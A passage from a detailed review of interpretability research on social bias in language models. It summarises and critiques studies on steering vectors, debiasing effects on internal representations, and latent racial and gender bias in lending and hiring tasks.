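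In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) used part of BBQ to build steering vectors for eight types of social bias. With tuning on BBQ, the average improvement was 12.8% on BBQ, 8.3% on a second benchmark and 1% on StereoSet. An edit should therefore also be tested on a bias benchmark that wasn't used to build it.

### Predicting side effects before steering

Testing every feature against every evaluation takes a lot of compute, so researchers have tried to predict which features will cause side effects when steered. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) reports two measures of a feature's effect, for 300 features in each of four models. Stability is how consistently steering the feature changes the logits in the same direction across texts. Collateral is the number of features in a later layer that change noticeably,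 divided by the size of the effect on the logits.

The predictions use only information available before steering, such as how close a feature's direction is to those of other features, which features tend to be active with it, and how widely its direction affects the logits. The reason for using directions comes from an approximation for small edits:

change in feature *j* ≈ α · (gradient of *j*) · (direction of the steered feature)

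Here α is the steering strength, and the gradient measures how feature *j* responds to small changes in the residual stream. Steering along a direction that overlaps with many of these gradients should disturb many features.

Duan then used the predictor to rank features outside its training data and compared those rated clean with those rated messy. In the table, higher stability and lower collateral are better.

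| Model | Stability, clean vs messy | Collateral, clean vs messy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.610 vs 0.538 | 3.49 vs 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 vs 0.803 | 0.682 vs 0.707 (not significant) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 vs 0.214 (not significant) | 0.433 vs 0.450 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 vs 0.212 (not significant) | 0.209 vs 0.281 |

The predictions helped with both properties only in GPT-2 Small. In Llama, the clean features caused about a quarter less collateral change but were no more stable. The most informative clue varied between models, so each model needs its own predictor, which can be trained only after steering a sample of that model's features. Duan did not test social bias. A change in another feature is also not necessarily harmful.

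Ong and colleagues predicted how steering would change a model's behaviour without steering it first. They studied 67 behaviours from areas such as coding, tutoring and safety. Steering one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average, and the effects were often asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The similarity between two steering directions is the same in either order, so it can't predict both effects correctly. It explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

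Their forecast for the effect of steering direction *v* on behaviour *j* is

forecast = (*Wv*) · *r*ⱼ

The matrix *W* estimates how a change at the steered layer will look a few layers later, and *r*ⱼ is a probe for the behaviour at that later layer. Both were trained on ordinary text from the unsteered model. For the strongest predicted side effects, the forecast direction was correct 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. The forecast was less accurate about the size of an effect than a prediction based only on which behaviours tend to change under steering.

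In principle, the same method could forecast how an edit for gender bias would affect bias about age or religion, if researchers had a probe for each. But it gets the direction of the effect wrong in at least a fifth of even the strongest cases. Its forecasts can help researchers decide what to test first, but they still have to test the edited model.

| Check | Failure it detects |
|---|---|
| Many random edits of equal size, and an edit for an unrelated behaviour | Other disturbances reduce the bias just as much |
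| Words like "mother", and texts that call a nurse "he" | The edit removed legitimate knowledge of gender |
| Bias tests for other groups, with ambiguous questions scored separately | Bias about another group increased |
| General benchmarks, with gender and occupation items scored separately | The model lost ability, perhaps only on some kinds of text |
| Perplexity and samples of free writing | The model writes broken or irrelevant text |
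| Separate probabilities for stereotyped, anti-stereotyped and unrelated answers | The bias reversed, or only unrelated answers changed |

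## What training, debiasing and reasoning change inside the model

Developers usually try to reduce bias without locating it first. They train the whole model further on balanced text or examples of good answers, or they prompt it to reason before it answers. A lower bias score afterwards doesn't show what happened to the components that link "nurse" to "she", so several studies have compared models' internal states before and after such changes.

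### How gender bias forms during pretraining

In *The Birth of Bias*, van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022) followed gender bias from the start of training in an LSTM, a type of network that predates the transformer and reads text one word at a time. They trained it for 40 passes through about 90 million words of English Wikipedia and saved copies of the model as it learned.

To track gender, they trained a classifier on the embeddings of 82 word pairs such as "son" and "daughter". Its accuracy was about 85% after the first pass and 93% after the third. They divide this development into three phases:

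- During formation, the first 30% of the first pass, different numbers in the embedding take turns as the best indicator of gender.
- During consolidation, up to about the third pass, the model settles on one number, the "gender unit", and gradually arranges its words around it.
- During specialization, the rest of training, the gender signal grows stronger. A classifier that uses only the gender unit is then about 90% accurate.

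Occupations spread out along the gender direction over the same period. "Nurse" began to lean female earlier than "receptionist", perhaps because it appears 783 times in the training text and "receptionist" only 66 times.

Van der Wal and colleagues then used INLP, the repeated projection method, to remove gender from the embeddings. Their bias score measures whether the model's vector for a sentence like "A janitor is playing the guitar" is closer to the version with "man" or the one with "woman". At the end of training, INLP lowered the average score from about 0.3 to just above 0.01, and the first three rounds hardly affected perplexity. It was much less effective after the first training pass, when gender was less concentrated. Biases about groups that appear less often in the training text may remain less concentrated even in a large model, which would make them harder to remove.

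The gender unit mainly separates female words from all others, while information about male words is spread over the rest of the embedding. The first round of projection therefore reduced female bias in the embeddings but increased male bias. In the sentence comparison, the same round mostly reduced male bias, which the researchers could not explain. Averaging over both genders would hide these differences.

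This is good evidence that gender can become more localized during training, but only for a small LSTM. The sentence comparison also uses the model's final vectors, so it doesn't show how the projections affect the words the model would generate.

### Removal, suppression and relocation

When further training lowers a bias score, the link between "nurse" and "she" may have changed in three ways, and each calls for different evidence:

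- **Removal:** the link is gone. Newly trained probes can't find it, and no change of prompt or task brings the bias back. Nobody can try every prompt, so this conclusion is always provisional.
- **Suppression:** the link survives but doesn't affect the output in the tested setting. The bias returns in another setting, and ablating the link prevents its return.
- **Relocation:** other components now produce the bias. Ablating the old components no longer reduces it, but ablating the new ones does.

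### Smaller differences after debiasing

In *What Changed?*, an early study of this kind, Jeoung and Diesner repeated the mediation analysis of Vig and colleagues on three retrained versions of GPT-2 Small. Two were retrained to reduce gender bias, one with counterfactual augmentation and the other with extra dropout. The third was retrained only to detect toxic comments. The total effect fell from 2.87 in the original model to 2.05 and 1.86 in the debiased versions, and to 0.12 in the toxicity detector. The neurons that changed most were in the first two layers, counting the embeddings as a layer.

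The toxicity training probably damaged definitional gender as well as reducing bias, because the total effect was only 0.12. Even an unbiased model should have a large total effect in this experiment, since "woman" is female by definition. The exact figures are also doubtful, because the study lists effects of 3.96 for male professions and 30.2 for female ones, both higher than the overall average of 2.87. On CrowS-Pairs, the dropout version was slightly more biased than the original.

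Nizhnichenkov, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Representation-Level Assessment of Bias Mitigation in Foundation Models*, compared the internal vectors of gender words and occupations in BERT with and without counterfactual augmentation, and in Llama 2 7B and its chat version, which Meta trained further on human feedback. Llama reads only from left to right, so they wrote prompts such as "The firefighter is a man. The man is a firefighter." The vector for the second "firefighter" can then reflect "man" from either sentence.

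The table compares how similar each model's last-layer vector for an occupation is to its vectors for male words and for female words. It shows the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the two sets of similarities, which is 0 if the sets have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap.

| Model and occupations | Original | Debiased or chat version |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, human resources | 0.260 | 0.129 |
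| BERT, plumber | 0.520 | 0.160 |
| Llama 2, female jobs, gender word in same sentence | 0.258 | 0.151 |
| Llama 2, male jobs, gender word in same sentence | 0.223 | 0.167 |
| Llama 2, female jobs, gender word in first sentence | 0.049 | 0.084 |
| Llama 2, male jobs, gender word in first sentence | 0.092 | 0.078 |

Five of the six gaps shrank, but all except the one for plumbers remained statistically significant. Nizhnichenkov and colleagues conclude that debiasing makes internal associations more balanced. However, a gap doesn't always reflect a stereotype, since "plumber" was closer to "female" than to "male" in the original BERT.

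The Llama comparison is weaker still, because the chat version differs from the original by its entire dialogue training. The last layer's vectors also serve mainly to predict the next word, so a change there may be weak evidence of what earlier layers represent. The study didn't measure whether the models' outputs became fairer or whether another prompt would bring the association back, so its results are compatible with either partial removal or suppression of the association.

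### Bias that returns in another task

Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, provide the best evidence for suppression. They fine-tuned three models on more than 12,000 examples designed to reduce gender bias, and report most of their results for Llama-3.1 8B. They gave the model prompts such as "My friend is a nurse", generated 60 continuations for each occupation, and calculated

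bias = (female continuations − male continuations) / all continuations

Fine-tuning moved the score for electricians from −0.90 to −0.17. To see whether the internal association had changed as much, the researchers measured the position of the model's vector at the end of each prompt along a gender direction built from pairs such as "she" and "he". After fine-tuning, the occupations were somewhat closer together along this direction, but still further apart than along random directions. Their order still predicted which occupations the original model had treated as male or female.

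The bias returned when the prompt asked the model to describe the person as people would have in the 1950s, with the gender roles of the time. The polarization score, which measures how far apart a model places different occupations, was 0.44 before fine-tuning and 0.39 in the fine-tuned model with this instruction. Ablating the gender direction lowered these scores to 0.08 and 0.11. This suggests that the model was using the direction, not just that the direction correlated with the bias.

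The 1950s instruction is a weak test of suppression, since even a fair model should be able to describe the gender roles of that decade. More ordinary requests give better evidence. Bouchouchi and colleagues found that fine-tuning didn't reduce the bias at all in bedtime stories about people in these occupations, but it reduced polarization from 0.28 to 0.08 in short reading exercises for English learners. The training therefore changed how the model wrote in some tasks but left an association that still affected others.

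The ablation doesn't show that the surviving association is purely stereotypical, because a direction built from "she" and "he" also encodes definitional gender. A model that always writes "they" would also score as unbiased, so a general loss of gender information could be mistaken for successful debiasing.

### Alignment and the two meanings of "black"

Alignment is further training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that alignment can lower one measure of racial bias and raise another. They compared the original Llama 3 70B with its aligned version on 9,232 prompts. Explicit prompts asked the model how strongly it agreed that black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". Implicit prompts asked the model to pair such words itself.

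Alignment reduced biased answers to the explicit prompts from 49.6% to 8.1%. But on the implicit prompts, the aligned model paired "black" with negative words, guilt or weapons 91.4% of the time, up from 64.1% before alignment, where 50% would mean no preference. The rate was 93.6% when the prompt stated that the words were colours, but 38.5% when it used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead. The aligned model therefore seems to treat "black" and "white" as colours unless something in the prompt indicates race.

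Sun and colleagues tested this explanation with activation patching in the 8B versions. They asked the model whether a masked word referred to race or colour, and replaced the activation at that word with one taken from "black" or "white" in another prompt. Their race-blind score is the resulting change in the probability of "color" minus the change in the probability of "race", averaged over layers. A positive score means the activation indicates colour more than race.

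| Source of the activation | Aligned model | Original model |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" or "white", implicit prompt | 0.188 | −0.022 |
| "Black" or "white", stated to be colours | 0.189 | −0.022 |
| Names associated with a race | −0.345 | −0.038 |
| "Black" or "white", explicit prompt | 0.005 | −0.051 |

In the aligned model, the ambiguous words behave almost exactly like colour words. The strong result for names shows that alignment hasn't removed the concept of race. The original model's scores are harder to interpret because they are close to zero even for names, which are unambiguous. Sun and colleagues take the scores as a sign that this model represents both meanings, but it has no training in following instructions, so the question may not work well on it.

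A second method supports their claim that alignment made race less prominent. When the researchers had the models describe their own internal vectors in words, the aligned model produced 74.4% fewer race-related descriptions than the original.

They suggest that representing race activates the model's safety training, which therefore stays inactive when the model represents "black" as a colour. The 8B model fits this explanation poorly, as representing race is evidently not enough to make its answers fair. On explicit prompts, its activations point about equally to race and colour, yet 61.1% of its answers are biased, compared with 8.1% for the 70B model.

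Their remedy is to make race more prominent. They inserted the activations of "black" and "white" from the text "Race: black and white" into the implicit prompts, which reduced biased pairings in the aligned 8B model from 97.3% to 71.2%. Insertion worked best in the early layers and had little effect after layer 18, probably because attention heads had by then copied the colour meaning to other words.

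They also fine-tuned the model with LoRA on 431 examples in which an ambiguous question about "black" and "white" gets an answer about race. The table's last column shows how often the model gave no clear answer.

| Layers fine-tuned | Implicit bias | Explicit bias | BBQ bias | No clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 61.1% | 46.5% | 0.7% |
| 1–20 | 42.3% | 11.5% | 26.4% | 3.7% |
| 21–32 | 58.7% | 15.1% | 40.7% | 17.4% |
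| All | 42.4% | 0.5% | 31.1% | 16.8% |

Increasing awareness of race reduced every measure of bias, which suggests that reducing bias is not simply a matter of erasing racial concepts. Intervening in the early layers worked best, mainly because the model still answered most questions. The advantage for implicit bias alone is small, since 42.3% and 58.7% are almost equally far from 50%. An answer that makes no pairings also counts as unbiased, so some of the reduction may come from evasive answers.

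Whether alignment increased racial bias depends on which colour associations count as racial bias. Sun and colleagues count any association that a reader could plausibly interpret as racial. Under a narrower definition, pairing the colour black with a revolver isn't a judgement about a social group. The explicit results are evidence of suppression that depends on context, but the implicit results may partly measure associations with colour rather than race.

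### Reasoning before answering

Asking a model to think step by step doesn't change its weights, so it can't remove a bias permanently. It could still stop the bias from affecting an answer, or change the internal states that lead to it. In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) looked for both effects in five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. All their questions had the format of BBQ's ambiguous half, where only the neutral answer is correct.

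The results varied by model and question set. The table shows two models without and with reasoning. (For the other three models, the paper's main results and appendix give conflicting figures.)

| Model and questions | Neutral answers | Stereotyped minus anti-stereotyped answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, BBQ | 43% → 76% | 23.5 → 5.7 points |
| Llama 3 8B, StereoSet | 32% → 40% | 14.5 → 19.6 points |
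| Mistral 7B, BBQ | 64% → 95% | 14.0 → −0.2 points |
| Mistral 7B, StereoSet | 60% → 60% | 17.7 → 19.2 points |

Reasoning helped a lot on BBQ and hardly at all on StereoSet. Pearman and colleagues suspect the models had seen BBQ during training, because some reasoning texts reproduced other BBQ items word for word. Explicitly biased statements appeared only in reasoning about the newest question set. A 200-token limit may also have cut off longer reasoning before it reached a conclusion.

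For the internal analysis, they studied three Qwen models on StereoSet and scored each attention head by how unequally it attended to the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped words:

score = Σ (*A*ₛ + *A*ₐ) · log(*A*ₛ / *A*ₐ)

*A*ₛ and *A*ₐ are the head's attention to the two words from one position, and the sum runs over all positions. Some clusters of heads attended more to the stereotyped word when the model chose the stereotyped answer, and more to the other word when it chose the opposite. With reasoning, attention was more balanced overall. But the researchers calculated the score after adding the model's answer to the prompt, so these heads may only be attending to the option the model has already chosen. Ablating them would show whether they influence the choice.

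The researchers also trained probes to predict the model's answer from its internal states. Most probes were accurate with and without reasoning, even in layers where attention showed little bias. The researchers conclude that gender bias remains in the hidden states. The evidence is weak because the probes read the state at the answer itself, where any model must represent the answer it has just given, biased or not.

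A better test would be to train a probe for stereotypical gender on the model's activations before it reasons, apply the same probe just before the answer, and then ablate the probe's direction. Without such a test, it is unclear whether the improvement on BBQ comes from suppressing the stereotype or from recognizing a familiar kind of question.

### Whether bias moves to other components

Relocation is hard to demonstrate because almost any further training changes which components rank highest. Jeoung and Diesner found the top attention heads in layer 0 of the original GPT-2, in layers 1 and 5 after counterfactual augmentation, and in layer 10 after toxicity training. They compared how these heads distributed attention on only two sentences. Prama and colleagues found that training Llama-2 on Shakespeare replaced nearly all of the top-ranked "we" edges, so a new ranking after debiasing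 may have nothing to do with bias.

Aggarwal, Gorti and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, report that distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, brings bias back and shifts it to different attention heads. They compared instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models with versions distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. In each of their 50 prompts, a car with failed brakes would kill either two criminals or two members of another group, such as women.

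They traced each model's choice with the logit lens, which converts the residual stream after every layer into word scores as if that layer were the last. The table shows the final probability of choosing the criminals and the first layer where that option scored higher than the other. For the distilled models, the two options' probabilities are rescaled to sum to 100%.

| Model | Chooses criminals | First layer ahead |
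|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 87.3% | 27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8% | 8 |
| Llama 8B, distilled | 58.6% | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5 4B | 100% | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 16.4% | 10 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 95.7% | 13 |

In the two instruction-tuned models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, the "criminals" option briefly led in the middle layers before the other option won. Aggarwal and colleagues interpret this as a safety mechanism that distillation weakens. They also say that distilled models commit to the biased answer earlier, but this is true only of the distilled Llama model. The distilled Qwen model switches three layers later than its counterpart.

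A more serious problem is that the experiment's sample prompt asks which group the car should save, yet the researchers treat choosing the criminals as prejudice against them. Their formula for rescaling the probabilities also implies that the criminals are always option 0. A model that tends to pick the first option would therefore look biased, which could explain why the smallest Qwen model already favours that option at layer 0. Criminals are also defined by their conduct, so a preference about whom to save is weak evidence of how a model treats women or ethnic minorities.

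The most influential attention head was in layer 8 of Llama 3.1 8B and in layer 30 of the distilled version. Ablating these heads changed the probability of choosing the criminals by only 0.2 and 1.4 percentage points respectively, so neither accounts for much of the behaviour. To show that distillation moved the influence from one head to the other, the researchers would have to ablate both heads in both models, with the order of the options reversed in half of the prompts. If it did, ablating the layer-8 head should matter only in the original model, and ablating the layer-30 head only in the distilled one.

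## Bias that remains inside models whose outputs look fair

Latent bias is a group difference in a model's internal representations that does not show in its measured outputs. This makes it harder to establish and interpret than the stereotypes Bouchouchi and colleagues found in debiased models, which were visible in the bedtime stories the models wrote. Two studies from 2026 report latent bias, one in mortgage decisions and the other in career advice and hiring.

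### Equal decisions on mortgage applications

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) asked Google's instruction-tuned Gemma-3-12B to act as a mortgage underwriter. They wrote 1,500 pairs of applications. The applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and US county, but one had a name associated with Black people and the other a name associated with white people. The model could answer only A (approve) or B (deny).

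The model approved 27.27% of the applications with white-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. The two decisions differed in only 22 pairs, 12 favoring the white applicant and 10 the Black applicant. This is good evidence of parity on this prompt, because a sample of this size would probably have revealed a gap of one percentage point. Approvals also rose with credit scores, so the model was not answering at random.

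Tripathy and Buckmann then compared the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, where it is about to write its decision. For each layer they calculated

*μ* = average of (activation with the Black-associated name − activation with the white-associated name)

The length of *μ* grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. The researchers conclude that the model amplifies a racial signal through most of its layers and suppresses it at the end as a kind of fail-safe.

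*μ* may grow simply because every layer adds to the residual stream, which usually makes the activations themselves longer with depth. It is about 1% as long as the activations both at layer 24, where it starts to grow, and at layer 46, where it peaks. The study's software library normally reports the last layer's output after the final normalization, which rescales the vector, so the drop in length to 8 may reflect this rescaling instead of a safeguard.

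### Steering approvals into denials

A difference in activations does not necessarily affect the decision, so Tripathy and Buckmann used *μ* as a steering vector. Adding it moves an activation towards the average for Black-associated names, and subtracting it moves the activation towards the average for white-associated ones. They steered every second layer on 100 of the pairs, with a strength α from 5 to 40. Before steering, the model had approved 32 white and 31 Black applicants in these pairs.

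| Name | Original decision | Steered towards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Approve | Black average | Almost all became denials (layers 18–24, α = 40) |
| Black | Approve | White average | Little change |
| White | Deny | Black average | Little change |
| Black | Deny | White average | Little change |

Steering in the early and late layers had little effect. Tripathy and Buckmann call the result an asymmetric bias because they expected a model that treats race symmetrically to flip approvals equally often for both groups.

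That expectation is doubtful, because the two groups' approvals were pushed in opposite directions. If moving towards the Black average makes denial more likely, moving towards the white average should make approval more likely, and that can't flip an application the model has already approved. Equal flip rates would suggest that any large push causes denials. The real asymmetry is that approved white applicants lost their approvals while few denied Black applicants gained one. This might be a one-way bias, but the model denied 73% of all applications and may have been more certain of its denials. Comparing changes in the logit difference between A and B, instead of the number of flips, would separate these explanations.

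The results in other models make the direction of the bias less certain. Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B also made equal decisions and had a growing internal difference. In Qwen, however, steering worked best in later layers and on applications with Black-associated names. It may have turned denials into approvals, which would fit the association in Gemma, or approvals into denials, which would suggest the opposite association. In Llama, steering didn't reliably flip decisions. At the layers where it had an effect, the combined probability of "A" and "B" fell below 0.5, which suggests that steering had disrupted the model's ability to answer.

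Tripathy and Buckmann also searched for race in dictionaries of about 16,000 features at four of Gemma's layers. The features that differed most between the two sets of names had no evident connection to race. Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that the information is spread over many features or that the dictionaries are too small. Ahsan and Wallace found a feature for Black identity in two earlier Gemma models, but they searched whole clinical notes, some of which stated the patient's race. If Tripathy and Buckmann read their features only at the last token, they could have missed one that was active at the applicant's name. The dictionary's reconstruction error could also obscure a difference of 1%.

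### A direction for expertise

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, started from a judgement about people instead of from race. They wrote one set of sentences by self-described experts, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and another by novices. The expertise vector *e* is the average activation on the first set minus the average on the second. The expertise score for a text is the position of its last token along this vector:

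*E* = *h* · *e* / ‖*e*‖

The tests used instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, with 100 questions from each of 20 professions. As expected, the score was higher when users said they worked in the relevant profession than when they named an unrelated one, and higher for adults than for children. Steering towards expertise also made the models' answers harder to read, as measured by sentence length and vocabulary.

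In a second task, the models read 111 résumés for an IT job and answered whether to hire each candidate. Fuentes and Mueller changed the names to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and steered the models with the same expertise vector.

| Model | Hired, steered down | Hired, unsteered | Hired, steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
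| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

The vector can clearly change hiring decisions, but the models may not normally rely on it. Without steering, the average scores of hired and rejected candidates differed by less than 1% in both Gemma models. In Llama, rejected candidates often had the higher score, although steering that model away from expertise more than halved its hiring rate. Fuentes and Mueller suggest that Llama relies more on other qualities, such as adaptability and teamwork.

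### Whether race and gender change the expertise score

According to the abstract, gender, race and socioeconomic status influence how a model represents a user's expertise, even where its behaviour shows no disparity. Fuentes and Mueller tested this by adding phrases such as "I'm a woman" to the professional questions. The main text describes differences in the expertise score by race and gender, but the caption of the results figure reports no significant differences for either.

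The figure shows both expertise scores and reading levels, so the caption may refer only to reading levels. That would agree with the main text, which says that race and gender affect the internal score but hardly affect the answers. The hiring results are harder to reconcile in this way. The main text concludes that internal signals also differ between groups in the hiring task, but the appendix reports no significant differences by race or gender in either expertise scores or hiring rates. In Gemma-2-9B, for example, the four groups' average scores ranged only from 67.0 to 67.3.

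Socioeconomic status had a clearer effect, but it also changed the reading level of the answers, so this bias is visible in the output. Some internal differences also contradict familiar stereotypes. Gemma-2-9B gave higher expertise scores to Black and Hispanic women than to other groups, and considerably lower ones to white men. Mentioning a relevant profession usually narrowed the gaps between groups in the other two models but often widened them in Gemma-2-9B.

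The study's evidence of fairness is also weaker for hiring than for mortgages. Each group's hiring rate comes from 111 résumés and has a margin of error of roughly 4 to 9 percentage points. Comparing decisions on the same résumé with different names would be more sensitive, and might reveal a small bias in the output that would make it unnecessary to posit a latent one.

### From an internal difference to a risk

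Both studies argue that testing outputs isn't enough. Their argument has four steps:

1. The model's activations differ between groups when nothing relevant to the decision does.
2. This difference can change the decision.
3. Something in the model normally prevents it from doing so, but might fail to in another setting.
4. If it failed, one group would be worse off.

Tripathy and Buckmann establish the internal difference, but it is weak evidence of bias because any model that can repeat an applicant's name has to represent different names differently. Tripathy and Buckmann also acknowledge that demographic information may have legitimate uses, so removing it could harm other abilities. A larger internal difference needn't mean a larger risk either. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for recommendation systems, describes the relationship between changes in outputs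 and internal representations as unresolved.

The steering results support the claim that the difference can change a decision, at least when a researcher magnifies it, but they don't show that anything suppresses it. Tripathy and Buckmann infer suppression from the late layers, where the difference persists but steering has little effect. A model that represented the name but never used it to judge credit would show the same pattern. The bedtime stories are better evidence of suppression because the bias came back in ordinary output.

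Evidence also suggests that parity in lending depends on the prompt. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) gave five open models a much shorter prompt, saying that a Black or white man with a given credit score had asked for a loan. Across their experiments, minority applicants were on average less likely to be approved or received worse terms. But the direction varied even within one model. At low credit scores, Mistral 7B offered Black applicants higher interest rates but was also more confident about approving them. These results support the worry that a model can pass one test and fail another. They also support testing outputs with more prompts, since Cook and Kazinnik found the disparity without looking inside the models.

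The claim that one group would be worse off relies on the one-way flips in Gemma, which may partly reflect the model's confidence in its original decisions. Fuentes and Mueller's results don't show that any race or gender is consistently disadvantaged.

### The strength of the steering

The main objection to the mortgage study is that it tested the racial signal only at 5 to 40 times its natural size. At layer 24, where *μ* is about 1% as long as the activations, this means adding a vector 5% to 40% of their length. A flipped decision under these conditions shows that a much stronger signal could change the outcome, but not that the signal has this effect when the model reads a real application.

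The original comparison of paired applications already tests a change of natural size, because changing the name shifts the activations by exactly the amount that occurs in normal use. Changing the name altered 22 of 1,500 decisions, almost equally in both directions. Adding *μ* at a strength of 1 at a single layer would also be useful, since it might reveal an influence that another part of the model usually cancels, but the experiments tested no strengths between 0 and 5.

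Fuentes and Mueller's steering has a similar problem, because its size isn't based on the difference between social groups. They added or subtracted five times the difference between experts and novices, and subtracted ten times that difference in Gemma-2-9B. Their results therefore show that a large change in represented expertise affects hiring decisions, but don't show that the small changes produced by a name do.

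A large push can also work through parts of the network that ordinary text never activates. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with a small network that assigns inputs to class A or B. One of its hidden units computes

max(0, *h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄)

The class A inputs are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the class B inputs are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The unit's value is zero for all four. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to the first class B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). This raises the unit's value to 0.5, which alone changes the network's answer to A. Even at the natural strength of 1, then, the intervention has the expected result without showing how the network recognizes A, because no real input activates that unit.

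Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, looked for such effects in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. On tasks such as choosing "he" or "she" after "The king from Paris said that", they shifted activations by up to five times the average difference between two classes. At most 0.2% of the shifts that changed the answer relied on individual neurons leaving their normal range. This is reassuring about moderate steering, but the check rarely detects abnormal combinations of individually normal neurons. When Liu and Chen planted artificial pathways in the models, it caught 80% to 94% of the cases where single neurons behaved abnormally, but at most 2.6% of those where only the combination was abnormal.

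This result is also hard to apply to the mortgage study. Most of the strengths there were well above 5, but multiplying a large difference by 5 can disturb a model more than multiplying a small one by 40. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that the right strength may vary between inputs, and that too much can have unintended effects. The fall in Llama's combined probability for "A" and "B" looks like one such effect.

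Grant and colleagues stress that the same intervention can be harmless for one conclusion and misleading for another. Strong steering can show whether someone with access to the activations could make Gemma deny loans, but it is much weaker evidence about whether Gemma has a suppressed prejudice that affects how it processes applications.

### Replies to the objection

Tripathy and Buckmann ran a placebo test to show that the effect depends on race and not simply on changing the name. They built new difference vectors from pairs in which both names were associated with the same race. These vectors were much shorter and flipped far fewer approvals.

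This shows that the two sets of names differ more systematically than names within a set, but not that the racial direction is special, because the researchers report no test with placebo vectors of equal length. Length matters because multiplying a shorter vector by forty produces a smaller intervention. Random directions of equal length would be another useful control.

Their second reply uses cross-layer steering to test whether the large difference in late layers was only accumulated noise. They took *μ* from layers 40 to 46 and added it at layer 24. At a strength of 10, the vector from layer 46 flipped all 32 white approvals, a stronger effect than layer 24's own vector had at that strength. They conclude that the late layers retain and amplify information relevant to the decision.

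The result also depends on vector length. Each vector is about 1% as long as the activations at its own layer, so the layer 46 vector is longer than the earlier one by roughly the factor by which activations grew between the two layers. If they grew fourfold, ten times the later vector is as long as forty times the earlier one. The result is still some evidence that the late direction keeps its meaning, provided that a random vector of the same length would flip fewer decisions, but it doesn't show that the signal became more potent.

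Racial disparities can reappear in the model's outputs after changes to the prompt or further training, although this doesn't establish that *μ* causes them.

### Interventions of natural size

The case for latent bias would be stronger if it rested on changes that could plausibly occur inside the model. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), which studies survey respondents' demographic identities, has a suitable design. It replaces an attention head's activation with one from another group, both at natural strength and amplified five times. One control shuffles the numbers within the replacement, which preserves its magnitude but destroys its structure. Applying this design to mortgage decisions would show whether race matters at its natural strength and whether the direction of the change matters more than its size.

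*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) tests a natural-size intervention on a model whose outputs are already biased. When Gemma 2B decided on university applications with racially suggestive names, it admitted 62% of white applicants and 50% of equally qualified Black applicants. Nguyen and Tan trained a search to find 500 of the model's 2,048 dimensions in which swapping two applicants' values would change the decision as swapping their names does. Swapping the values in those dimensions had the same effect on the decision as swapping the names in up to 85% of tests.

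They then replaced every applicant's values in those dimensions with the average across races. This reduced their bias score, the average spread between decisions for the same profile with names from four racial groups, by 57% in the admissions task and 38% in a hiring task. Replacing the values with an average gives better evidence that the model was using this information than multiplying them does. The edit slightly overcorrected in the admissions task, where the model then admitted 63% of Black applicants and 58% of white applicants.

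Nguyen and Tan compared averaging the race dimensions with deleting random ones, and the deletion made the model reject everybody. Averaging random dimensions would have been a fairer control. The edit was also sensitive to the prompt. When they presented the same kind of application as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, the edit cut the overall admission rate from about 41% to 4%.

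## Whether internal measurements predict biased behaviour in realistic use

Researchers who locate bias inside a model usually hope to predict how the model will treat people. Van der Wal and colleagues point out that debiasing a model's internal representations would probably help in many tasks at once, but only if those representations cause the behaviour. Most of the evidence that they do comes from short prompts such as "The nurse said that", which few people would type.

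### What prediction would mean

An internal score predicts behaviour if higher scores go with more biased behaviour in a task that people use the model for. Researchers can look for this relationship in three kinds of comparison:

- **Across models:** the models with the highest scores should treat equally qualified men and women most differently.
- **Across prompts:** a single model should have higher scores on the job adverts where its hiring gap is larger.
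- **Across edits:** the edits that lower the score most should also reduce the hiring gap most.

The usual measure of how well an internal score predicts behaviour is the correlation *r*, which runs from −1 to 1, or its square, *R*², the share of the variation in behaviour explained by a straight-line relationship with the score. Both require scores and behaviour that vary across several data points. An experiment on one model with one edit supplies only one point, so it can't yield either statistic, however large the edit's effect.

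### Word embeddings and the systems built on them

The first large test used static word embeddings. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) studied the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), then the most common internal measure. For each word *w*, it calculates

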